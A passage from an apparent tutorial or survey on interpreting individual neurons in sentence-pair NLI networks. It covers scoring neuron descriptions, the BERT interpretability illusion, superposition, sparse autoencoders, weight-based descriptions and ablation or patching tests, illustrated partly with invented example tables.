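Some of the errors are informative. A neuron described as "days of the week" was also active for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and inactive for days that didn't follow "on". Another, described as "small or minor changes", was about equally active for big or major ones. Among 100 descriptions that missed some activations, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the neuron was also active for the opposite of its description. Most of the other missed activations had no clear connection with the description.

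Opposites matter especially in NLI because they often separate contradiction from entailment. A neuron described as responding to "conflicting postures" might respond equally to matching ones, as neuron 17 in the coupled LSTMs may respond to matching colours. Testing the description on near misses, such as pairs with matching postures, would reveal this, but a random sample might contain too few.

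The wording of a description can also make it hard to test. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contained "related to", and many had the form "a general concept, specifically a narrower one", which leaves it unclear whether the rest of the general concept counts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that language models often give generic descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics". People write vague descriptions too, such as "words related to color" in the Deep Fusion table. Before testing that description, a researcher would have to decide whether both sentences need a colour word and whether "dark" or "striped" counts.

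Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carry the described concept to the model's output. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The tests themselves used similar tasks, such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 description had about as much effect as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the information was present in the layer. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

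### Scores that fail simple checks

Researchers have used many scores for descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 of them with two sanity checks. Both start from the list of inputs that fit a correct description. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

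To see why some scores fail, consider an invented neuron that is active for 100 of 10,000 sentence pairs:

| | Perfect description | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision doesn't count the active pairs that a description misses, and recall doesn't count the inactive pairs that it wrongly predicts to be active. Accuracy, the share of all pairs predicted correctly, differs little between descriptions because nearly all pairs are inactive. A description that fits no pairs would still have an accuracy of 99 per cent.

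Only five scores clearly passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all cutoffs. Correlation passed on randomly drawn inputs but failed the extra-labels test on the top-and-random mixture. Oversampling the strongest inputs makes correlation behave more like recall, so it favours descriptions that are too broad.

The study also used neurons with known functions, such as those in the output layer of a classifier, and measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and top-and-random correlation 0.66. The scores that use the full range of activations probably did better because a cutoff discards information.

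For an LSTM neuron, correlation is a better choice than cosine similarity, because cosine similarity changes if a constant is added to every activation. F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, so reporting one is enough. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and precision and recall are still worth reporting next to any combined score because they show what kind of mistake the description makes.

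Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) still score descriptions by accuracy. In *DLM-Scope*, they gave a language model a description of a feature and a set of unlabelled texts, and measured how accurately it predicted which texts would activate the feature. This is a proper blind test, but the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts activate the feature.

### How well current descriptions do

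FADE, the evaluation by Puri and colleagues, uses four scores, each with a maximum of 1. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features from one layer, so the averages include the failures. The table shows one of their best settings for each type of unit:

| Score | What it tests | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does text written from the description activate the unit more than random text? | 0.69 | 0.61 |
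| Responsiveness | Do existing texts that fit activate it more than those that don't? | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Purity | Do the texts with high activations fit the description? | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the activation make the model write more about the concept? | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Clarity compares every text written from the description with every random text:

$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$

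Here $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the text written from the description has the higher activation. A clarity of 0.69 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.85, and a clarity of 0 to a $p$ of 0.5. Responsiveness uses the same formula for existing texts.

Current descriptions therefore predict activations fairly well on average, but many units are also active for texts that don't fit their descriptions. Faithfulness is close to zero for ordinary neurons, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found. Faithfulness measures only increases in the concept, so it can miss neurons that suppress one.

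Clarity and responsiveness shouldn't be used alone, by the standards of the sanity checks. Both are rescaled versions of a score that failed the missing-labels test, so they can rate narrow descriptions too highly. Purity helps because it falls when unrelated texts activate the unit. Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions that another group had produced and scored by simulation. The top 10 per cent by simulation score were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity.

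FADE uses a language model to judge whether a text fits the concept. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of GPT-4o mini, their usual judge, with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as showing no trace of the concept and 79 per cent of those it rated as clearly showing it, but on only 45 per cent of the partial cases, which FADE leaves out. Agreement between two models from one company doesn't show that people would agree with them, so a researcher should check a sample by hand.

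### What must change for sentence pairs

The language studies in this section are all about models that read a single text, and some of the other evidence comes from image networks. None of the scores above shows how well descriptions work in a sentence-pair network. The definitions still apply, but parts of the test have to change.

For single-text models, researchers often score each token. With sentence pairs, it makes more sense to score each pair once, using the neuron's highest activation over the whole grid or, in a cross-encoder, over all tokens. Raters need to see both sentences, because neither alone can show whether the colours differ. A language model that writes the description also needs the word pairs that caused each activation, not just one text with a number at each token.

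The description should compete with simpler ones on the same pairs, especially those that mention only one sentence. Here are invented results for the colour neuron, which is active for 400 of 10,000 pairs:

| Description | Pairs that fit | Fit and activate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences mention two different colours | 200 | 120 | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Both sentences mention a colour | 480 | 352 | 73% | 88% | 0.80 |
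| The hypothesis mentions a colour | 700 | 368 | 53% | 92% | 0.67 |
| The premise mentions a colour | 2,500 | 375 | 15% | 94% | 0.26 |

"Both sentences mention a colour" is the best of the four descriptions. The neuron depends on both sentences, but it doesn't require the colours to differ. If "the hypothesis mentions a colour" had scored just as well, there would be little reason to claim that the neuron compares the sentences. After choosing the best of several descriptions, the researcher should score it again on new pairs, since it may have scored highest by chance. Splitting the development set in half leaves the test set unused, so it can supply these pairs.

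The label could also explain the neuron's activity. Most SNLI pairs with clashing colours are probably contradictions, so a neuron that responds to contradictions in general would be active for many of them. The researcher can check this by calculating precision among contradictions only and comparing it with how often the neuron is active for contradictions without colours. If the two rates are similar, colour has little effect on the neuron's activity.

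Test pairs written by a language model are useful for measuring precision because they can include combinations that are rare in the corpus. But the model might use the same nouns in both sentences of every pair, and a neuron that responds to repeated nouns would then appear to respond to colours. Existing pairs are better for measuring recall, since pairs written to fit the description can't show what else activates the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends combining generated and existing inputs, as Huang and colleagues had already done for single texts.

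## Why the highest activations can mislead

A description can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about the neuron. If the new sentence pairs come from the same corpus as the old ones, they share its topics and phrasing. The strongest activations may also follow a different rule from the weaker ones, or reflect only one of several things that activate the neuron.

### One neuron, three corpora, three descriptions

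The best-known demonstration concerns BERT. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, wanted to find out what the neurons in its final layer respond to. They used BERT as it was after pre-training, without fine-tuning it for any task. A marker at the start of each sentence has a final-layer vector of 768 numbers, which often serves as a summary of the sentence. They treated each of these numbers as a neuron and recorded it for 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

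| Corpus | Sentences | Source | Built from sentence pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 164,246 | Questions on the website Quora | Yes, pairs of questions that may be duplicates |
| QNLI | 58,645 | Wikipedia passages | Yes, a question with a possible answer |
| Wiki | 203,736 | Random Wikipedia text | No |
| Books | 198,085 | Online novels | No |

Although two of the corpora contain pairs, BERT received one sentence at a time, so this is not a study of a sentence-pair network.

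The sentences that activate neuron 221 most follow a different pattern in each corpus. In QQP, they are questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In QNLI, they begin with a date and report an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In Books, they describe someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list looks coherent on its own, so a researcher with only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt that its pattern described the neuron.

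To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. A set contained either a neuron's top ten, ten random sentences, or the top ten for a random direction, which is a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set:

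| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences that fit the pattern (average, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. If each neuron had one meaning that held in every corpus, the average would be close to 1. It is unclear how many neurons the average covers, but the number is small if the average is based on the 25 sets in the table, which are spread over the four corpora.

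Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for images.

### Why almost any direction gives a tidy list

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and sentences on similar subjects cluster together. A neuron's top sentences are the points furthest along one axis, and they often come from the same cluster.

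Here is an invented example with two neurons and two clusters per corpus:

| Corpus | Cluster | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Questions | School mathematics | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| Encyclopedia | Events with dates | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| Encyclopedia | Animals | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The top list for neuron 1 contains songs in the first corpus and dated events in the second. The mixture in the last column produces equally coherent lists, with mathematics in one corpus and animals in the other. Some cluster always lies furthest along any direction, whether or not the network uses that direction.

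Several measurements support this explanation. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions of the space. The top sentences also resembled their nearest neighbours more where annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a measure of overlap) than where they had found none (0.010), which suggests that the patterns come from clusters.

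Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In QQP, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1 or 10 per cent, so outliers are not the main cause.

Annotators also introduce error. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6, so annotators probably saw some patterns that weren't there.

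Some directions do keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce this pattern for 1.7 per cent of the combinations of a neuron and a word. In single corpora, it appeared for 23 to 30 per cent. It appeared in all four corpora at once for only 1.9 per cent, but chance would give practically none. The words that changed most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which a person reading ten sentences about songs would hardly notice. Checking how word frequencies change over the whole range of activations can reveal a consistent response that is hard to see in the top sentences.

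### What this means for studies that used only SNLI

The Fudan researchers and Mu and Andreas took their examples only from SNLI, whose premises are photo captions. Many captions describe what people wear and do, often outdoors, so certain properties nearly always occur together. Colour words, for example, often describe clothes. A neuron that responds to two different colours could therefore have the same top pairs in SNLI as one that responds to two different descriptions of clothing. Their top pairs would differ in a corpus where colours describe cars, walls and flags.

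The result for BERT doesn't apply directly here, however. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, whereas the grid networks were trained on captions, so a description based on captions covers the kind of text they were trained on. In the coupled LSTMs, max pooling also gives the classifier the maximum of each neuron separately, never the maximum of a random mixture, so training favors neurons that are useful individually. Neither Fudan paper compares neurons with random mixtures, so it is unknown whether this makes the neurons' top lists more trustworthy.

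A natural way to check whether a neuron responds to the same thing across genres is to make a separate top list for each genre in MNLI and give the lists to raters who don't know which belong to the same neuron. Lists for random mixtures and random sentence pairs serve as baselines. A network trained on both SNLI and MNLI is better for this check, because one trained only on captions may behave strangely on legal or telephone language just because the words are new to it. If the patterns differ between lists, the description should name the corpus it applies to, as in "in photo captions, active for two different colours".

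### Weaker activations can follow another rule

A list from many corpora still covers only a narrow range of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco examined the whole range for neurons in image networks. They used K-means to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest. For each cluster, they searched for the logical rule of up to three concepts that best matched the image regions with activations in that range. They scored each match by IoU, as Mu and Andreas did.

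The original program took about an hour per search, which was too slow for five searches per neuron. A quick estimate of the highest IoU each rule could reach was added so that the program could skip hopeless rules. In a test on 100 neurons, this cut the average number of rules it had to score in full from 39,656 to 129, and a search took less than two minutes.

At the low end, the rules were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few rules recurred for many neurons. Untrained networks produced rules of this kind in every range. La Rosa and colleagues therefore call such ranges unspecialised, meaning that the neuron doesn't recognise anything specific there. The table shows how often this happened among 128 random neurons from each of two networks:

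| Range of activations | ResNet18 (never negative) | DenseNet161 (can be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

In both networks, the unspecialised activations are those around zero. DenseNet's neurons have specific rules at both ends of the range. If LSTM neurons behave similarly, their strongly negative activations may have their own meaning, which would matter most in lower blocks and in separate encoders.

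IoU was misleading here, as it was for unit 473 in the NLI network. In ResNet18, IoU averaged 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest, so the least informative rules had the best scores.

The rules often became narrower as activations rose above the unspecialised range. One neuron responded to streets in general at moderate activations and to streets in more specific settings at higher ones. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When the researchers read the rules for 128 neurons, they found that about 85 per cent had unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges. Mu and Andreas, using only the highest activations, had found 31 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since five rules are more likely to include unrelated concepts than one, and La Rosa and colleagues caution that such judgements are subjective.

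These findings come only from images and, according to the paper, other kinds of data may behave differently. The procedure is easy to copy for sentence pairs, though. A researcher can divide a neuron's maxima into five ranges, describe a sample from each without looking at the others, and repeat this for an untrained network. A colour neuron might respond to clashing colours at the top, any two colours in the middle, and any mention of clothes below that. If so, the classifier receives a moderately high value for many pairs without a clash, and "clashing colours" would poorly describe what the neuron contributes.

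### Superposition

The neuron for windmills, closets and amusement parks is polysemantic. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as:

$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$

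Here $x$ is the vector of $n$ neuron activations, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons ($m \gg n$), but nearly all the $a_j$ are zero for any one input.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
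|---|---|---|
| A: different colours | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| B: negation in the hypothesis | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| C: different numbers of people | 0.50 | −0.87 |

The next layer can detect a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the result for A is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. For B and C it is −0.5, which becomes 0. The next layer can therefore recover each feature perfectly from two neurons when no other feature is present.

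Superposition works well only if features rarely occur together. When A and C are both present, the activations are (1.00, 0.00), and the next layer gets 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. When all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

Neuron 1 responds equally to A and C, so its list mixes differences in colour with differences in the number of people. The top examples contain both, because the neuron reaches 1.00 only when both are present. A reader might see two men in blue paired with one man in red, then a girl in white paired with three girls in pink, and conclude that the neuron requires both differences. The weaker activations, at 0.50, would show that either difference is enough to activate it.

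A max pooling layer would break this arrangement, because B produces no positive activation in either neuron. The layer just before pooling may therefore have less room for superposition than the layers below it. Polysemantic neurons can still occur there, and neuron 9 in the coupled LSTMs, which responds to skateboards, sidewalks and postures, may be one.

### Splitting a neuron into several descriptions

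When a neuron has several meanings, a single description tends to be vague or cover only one of them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, a different team from the Fudan researchers, instead give each meaning its own description:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the texts that most activate the neuron and drafts broad descriptions.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment".
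3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording and keeps the most typical one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining description up to five times. Each time it proposes eight versions, and the program keeps the one whose predicted activations correlate best with the neuron's actual activations.

The method was tested on three language models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons from each of four layers. The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had 4.5 to 5.5 meanings on average, and those in the two smaller models had 2.2 to 2.5. The last step raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

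This gain is smaller than it may appear. The comparison is with the same method minus the rewriting step, so it measures the benefit of rewriting, not of splitting. If the reported scores come from the texts that the program used to choose among up to 40 versions, part of the gain is due to chance.

The number of meanings is uncertain too, because the program groups descriptions by their wording, not by the texts that activate the neuron. One neuron received three descriptions: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town, so these are narrower and wider versions of one meaning. The first draft of another neuron's description was about words for calculation, such as "Compute", but the final list contains only features of computer code.

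Golimblevskaia and colleagues group the activating texts by cause instead. For each text, they record which earlier features and attention heads contributed most to the activation, then cluster texts with similar contributors. They applied this to transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many more features, few of which are active at once. The average feature had 1.05 clusters in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B and 4.5 in layer 7, so even units designed to have a single meaning may have several causes.

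For sentence pairs, the word pairs from the replacement test provide a simple version of this. If half of a neuron's top entries depend on colours and the other half on numbers of people, the researcher should describe and score each half separately, then measure precision and recall for the combined description, "different colours or different numbers of people".

### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to neurons

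If superposition is correct, the neuron is the wrong unit to describe, and a researcher should look for the feature directions themselves. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to turn a layer's activations $x$ into a long list of features $z$ and then to rebuild $x$ from that list. Training minimises

$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours small and zero values in $z$. Each feature has its own direction, and ideally a single meaning. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as neurons, or 73,728 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The search for top pairs works the same way as before, with a feature's activation in place of a neuron's.

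Even if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its inputs accurately, its features may not be the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features present at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. In a sentence-pair network, a sparse autoencoder might similarly find a feature for colours but miss one for a rarer relation.

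They also trained versions in which part of the autoencoder had to stay at or near its random starting values. On real language models, these did nearly as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise editing of the model's behaviour. High scores on the usual tests therefore can't confirm that the features are real. The result doesn't show that normal training achieves nothing, because the restricted versions could still learn in their other parts. It resembles what Bolukbasi and colleagues found for random directions, so researchers still need a random baseline when they change the unit of analysis.

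### Reading descriptions from the weights

Another response to the dependence on a corpus is to look at the weights, which are the same whatever text the network processes. Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose a method of this kind, WeightLens, for transcoder features:

1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with exceptionally high results.
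2. Find earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on these candidate tokens and keep only those that activate the feature.

The method needs neither a corpus nor a language model to write the description. It found validated tokens for 59 per cent of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In a FADE evaluation of about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B, its descriptions scored at least as high as those based on top activations for clarity and responsiveness, but lower for purity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that many features also depend on context, which the method misses. When the method found no valid description for a feature, the description based on activations was also poor.

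Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, apply the idea to ordinary neurons and split their meanings at the same time. Their method, ROTATE, starts by giving every token a score, the product of its vector and the neuron's weight vector $w$. It then measures the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 1 and the others 0, the kurtosis is 95, whereas for a bell curve it is 0. Neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept had unusually high kurtosis, so the method looks for a nearby direction $v$ with a higher value by minimising

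$-\lambda \log(1 + \mathrm{kurtosis}) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$

The last two terms penalise directions that differ too much from the neuron's own. The program then ignores the tokens with extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Each result, called a channel, should correspond to one of the neuron's meanings.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested channels from 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For between 46 and 71 per cent of the channels, text written from the channel's description activated the neuron more than neutral text did. For sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons, the figure was 33 to 49 per cent. When the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's weights, the neuron's activation fell to about zero on texts that matched that channel and hardly changed on others. This is good evidence that the channels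 separate different causes of activation.

They also combined the channels into one description per neuron and had a language model compare it with descriptions based on top activations. On each neuron's 100 strongest texts, the new descriptions did about as well as those another method produced from top texts and token scores together. On texts ranked 100 to 500, they won 63 to 69 per cent of the comparisons with the strongest method based on activations alone. The advantage is therefore largest on texts below the top 100, where top lists are weakest. The new descriptions still depend partly on a corpus, because although finding the channels requires no text, the language model that described them was given their top-activating examples as well as their tokens.

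No one has tried either method on a sentence-pair network, where the main difficulty is that weights give lists of single words rather than pairs. In a coupled LSTM, the weights for the premise word produce one list and the weights for the hypothesis word produce another. If both lists contain colours, the neuron could be responding to pairs of different colours, pairs of identical colours or any pair of colours.

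With a grid network, a researcher can avoid this problem by running the network on every combination of a one-word premise and a one-word hypothesis, such as "red" and "green". With 2,000 words, this produces 4 million cells, about three and a half times as many as in the SNLI development set. The resulting top list doesn't depend on which words occur together in captions, and it includes pairs that the corpus lacks. However, one-word sentences are unlike anything in the training data, and they can't show how context affects the neuron. If (red, green) is high in this list and (red, red) is low, that is evidence from outside the captions that the neuron detects clashes, but only full sentences can show whether it also responds to the colour of the trousers.

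## Does the neuron affect the model's answer?

A neuron can respond to a relation that the network never uses. The later layers may give its activation almost no weight, or other neurons may outweigh it. A good description only predicts when the neuron is active, so to find out whether it affects the answer, the researcher has to change its activation while keeping the sentences the same, and see whether the predicted label changes. Editing the sentences instead, as Mu and Andreas did to mislead their network, changes many neurons at once. Causal scores such as FADE's faithfulness also involve changing the activation, but they measure the effect on what a language model writes rather than on the label a network predicts.

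### Ablating the neuron

Ablation replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. In a network with max pooling over the whole grid, the easiest place to do this is just after the pooling layer, where each neuron has one number per sentence pair. The researcher then counts how many predicted labels change, separately for sentence pairs that fit the description and pairs that don't. Here are invented results for a neuron described as "clashing colours":

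| Ablated | Pairs with clashing colours | Contradictions without colours | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour neuron | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Random neurons of similar activity (average) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The colour neuron affects the answer mainly where its description applies. If 24 per cent of the labels changed in every column, the neuron would matter to the network, but not because of colours. The random neurons should have an average and spread of activations similar to the colour neuron's, because zeroing a neuron that is always close to zero changes almost nothing. In a network with only 50 neurons, the researcher can ablate each of the others in turn instead of sampling them.

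Counting changed labels is better than measuring accuracy, because an ablation can correct mistakes as well as cause them. The margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, is also worth recording because it can reveal an effect too small to change the label.

Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average can give different results, so it is safest to report both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero lies outside the natural range of activations, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the neurons' function. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their average hurt performance more than setting them to zero in a network that classifies small photos.

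A second prediction on the same input is an even more convincing control than a random neuron. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses Sudoku boards on which two cells each have only one possible digit. Ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the score of its correct digit by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. For NLI, the closest equivalent is one premise with two contradicting hypotheses, one with the wrong colour and one with the wrong posture. Ablating a colour neuron should affect only the prediction for the wrong-colour hypothesis.

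### Setting it to its value from another sentence pair

Ablation removes everything the neuron contributes, so a researcher can test a specific relation by instead replacing the neuron's activation with its value from another sentence pair. Suppose its pooled activation is 0.60 for a pair that mentions a red shirt and a green shirt, and 0.10 for a minimal pair in which both shirts are red. Copying 0.10 into the clashing pair should move the prediction away from contradiction, and copying 0.60 into the matching pair should move it towards contradiction. As before, the researcher counts the changed labels on pairs that fit the description and on pairs that don't, and repeats the test with random neurons.

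The test also needs a control that copies the neuron's activation between pairs of the same kind. If a pair has clashing colours, copying the activation from another such pair, like "a blue hat" and "a black hat", should change the model's answer little, because the relation is the same. Copying between two pairs without colours should also have little effect.

Zeroing a group of neurons can affect the answer more than zeroing random neurons does, even if the group carries nothing specific to the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons per question. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values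 with their values from other questions hardly changed the margin.

This happened because these neurons were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. The model depended on the constant signal, but there was no evidence that it represented a particular capital. In a sentence-pair network, zeroing a neuron that always outputs about 0.5 could similarly change many labels, even if the neuron doesn't distinguish clashing colours from matching ones.

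### Scaling it up and down

Scaling multiplies the activation by a series of factors, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the network uses the neuron as a sign of contradiction, the margin should shift steadily with the factor, and more labels should change as the factor moves away from 1. Scaling randomly chosen neurons of similar activity by the same factors shows how much of this would happen anyway.

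Multiplying the neuron's activation is a weak test on pairs that don't fit the description, because the activation is already low and doubling 0.10 gives only 0.20. Setting the activation to a fixed value such as 0.60 is more informative, provided that the neuron reaches this value naturally.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. They compare two versions of an input, such as a true and a false statement. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the original input, $a'$ its activation on the other version, and $v$ the value that the researcher puts in its place. The dose is:

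$\lambda = \dfrac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \dfrac{a + a'}{2}$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two versions, and −1 swaps in the value from the other version. For the colour neuron, with $a = 0.60$, $a' = 0.10$ and an average of 0.20 over the dataset:

| Intervention | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1.20 | 3.4 |
| None | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Dataset average | 0.20 | −0.6 |
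| Value from the matching pair | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Zero | 0.00 | −1.4 |

Zeroing this neuron therefore changes its value by 0.60, which is 50% more than the 0.40 change from setting it to the average. Two researchers could report different effects for the same neuron because they changed its value by different amounts.

### Why a text edit can hide the neuron's effect

Max pooling makes text edits particularly misleading. In another invented example, the premise is "A man in a red shirt and blue jeans" and the hypothesis is "The man wears a green shirt and black jeans". The colour neuron's activation is 0.60 at (red, green), 0.55 at (blue, black) and below 0.20 elsewhere:

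| Change | Value that the classifier receives | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| Hypothesis: green → red | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Hypothesis: black → blue | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Both edits | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Neuron set to its average | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Neuron set to zero | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Removing the top word pair lowers the pooled value by only 0.05, because the next-highest cell takes its place. The edit shows that the shirts aren't essential, since the jeans still contradict the premise. It doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant, because ablating the neuron could still change the label.

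Setting only the top cell to zero repeats the mistake, because pooling then selects the 0.55. The researcher has to change either the pooled value or every cell in the neuron's grid. In a lower block of a stacked network, no pooling follows, so the researcher has to change every cell.

This experiment would take little compute in the coupled LSTMs of Liu and colleagues. A researcher could store the 50 pooled activations for every SNLI development pair (500,000 numbers in all) and rerun only the last layers for each ablation.

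### Why an ablation can hide it too

Ablation can also understate a neuron's importance if other neurons carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B both detect clashing colours, both have an activation of 0.60, and the next layer computes $\tanh(5(A + B))$:

| Set to zero | Output of the next layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.000 | |
| A | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| A and B | 0.000 | 1.000 |

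Each neuron looks useless when ablated alone, but the network loses the information when both are ablated. The double difference, which earlier isolated the joint effect of two words, can do the same for two neurons. Here the fall from ablating both is 0.99 greater than the sum of the two separate falls. With 50 neurons, a researcher can test all 1,225 pairs. In larger networks, they can start with neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

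Yavuz measured this kind of redundancy with two-step questions, such as one about the villain in the story whose main character is Simba. The correct answer is "Scar", and "Simba" is the intermediate answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

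He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Finding one set of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that set alone. The effect of the replacement also wasn't entirely specific, because activations from a different two-step question lowered the margin considerably too.

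Neurons that work against the ablated one can hide its effect in another way. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether short statements were true. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two neurons for those from the opposite version of the statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the margin. These neurons are far from redundant, yet some later ones partly cancel their effect. For a later neuron $r$, its contribution $E_r$ to the margin was close to a straight line:

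$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$

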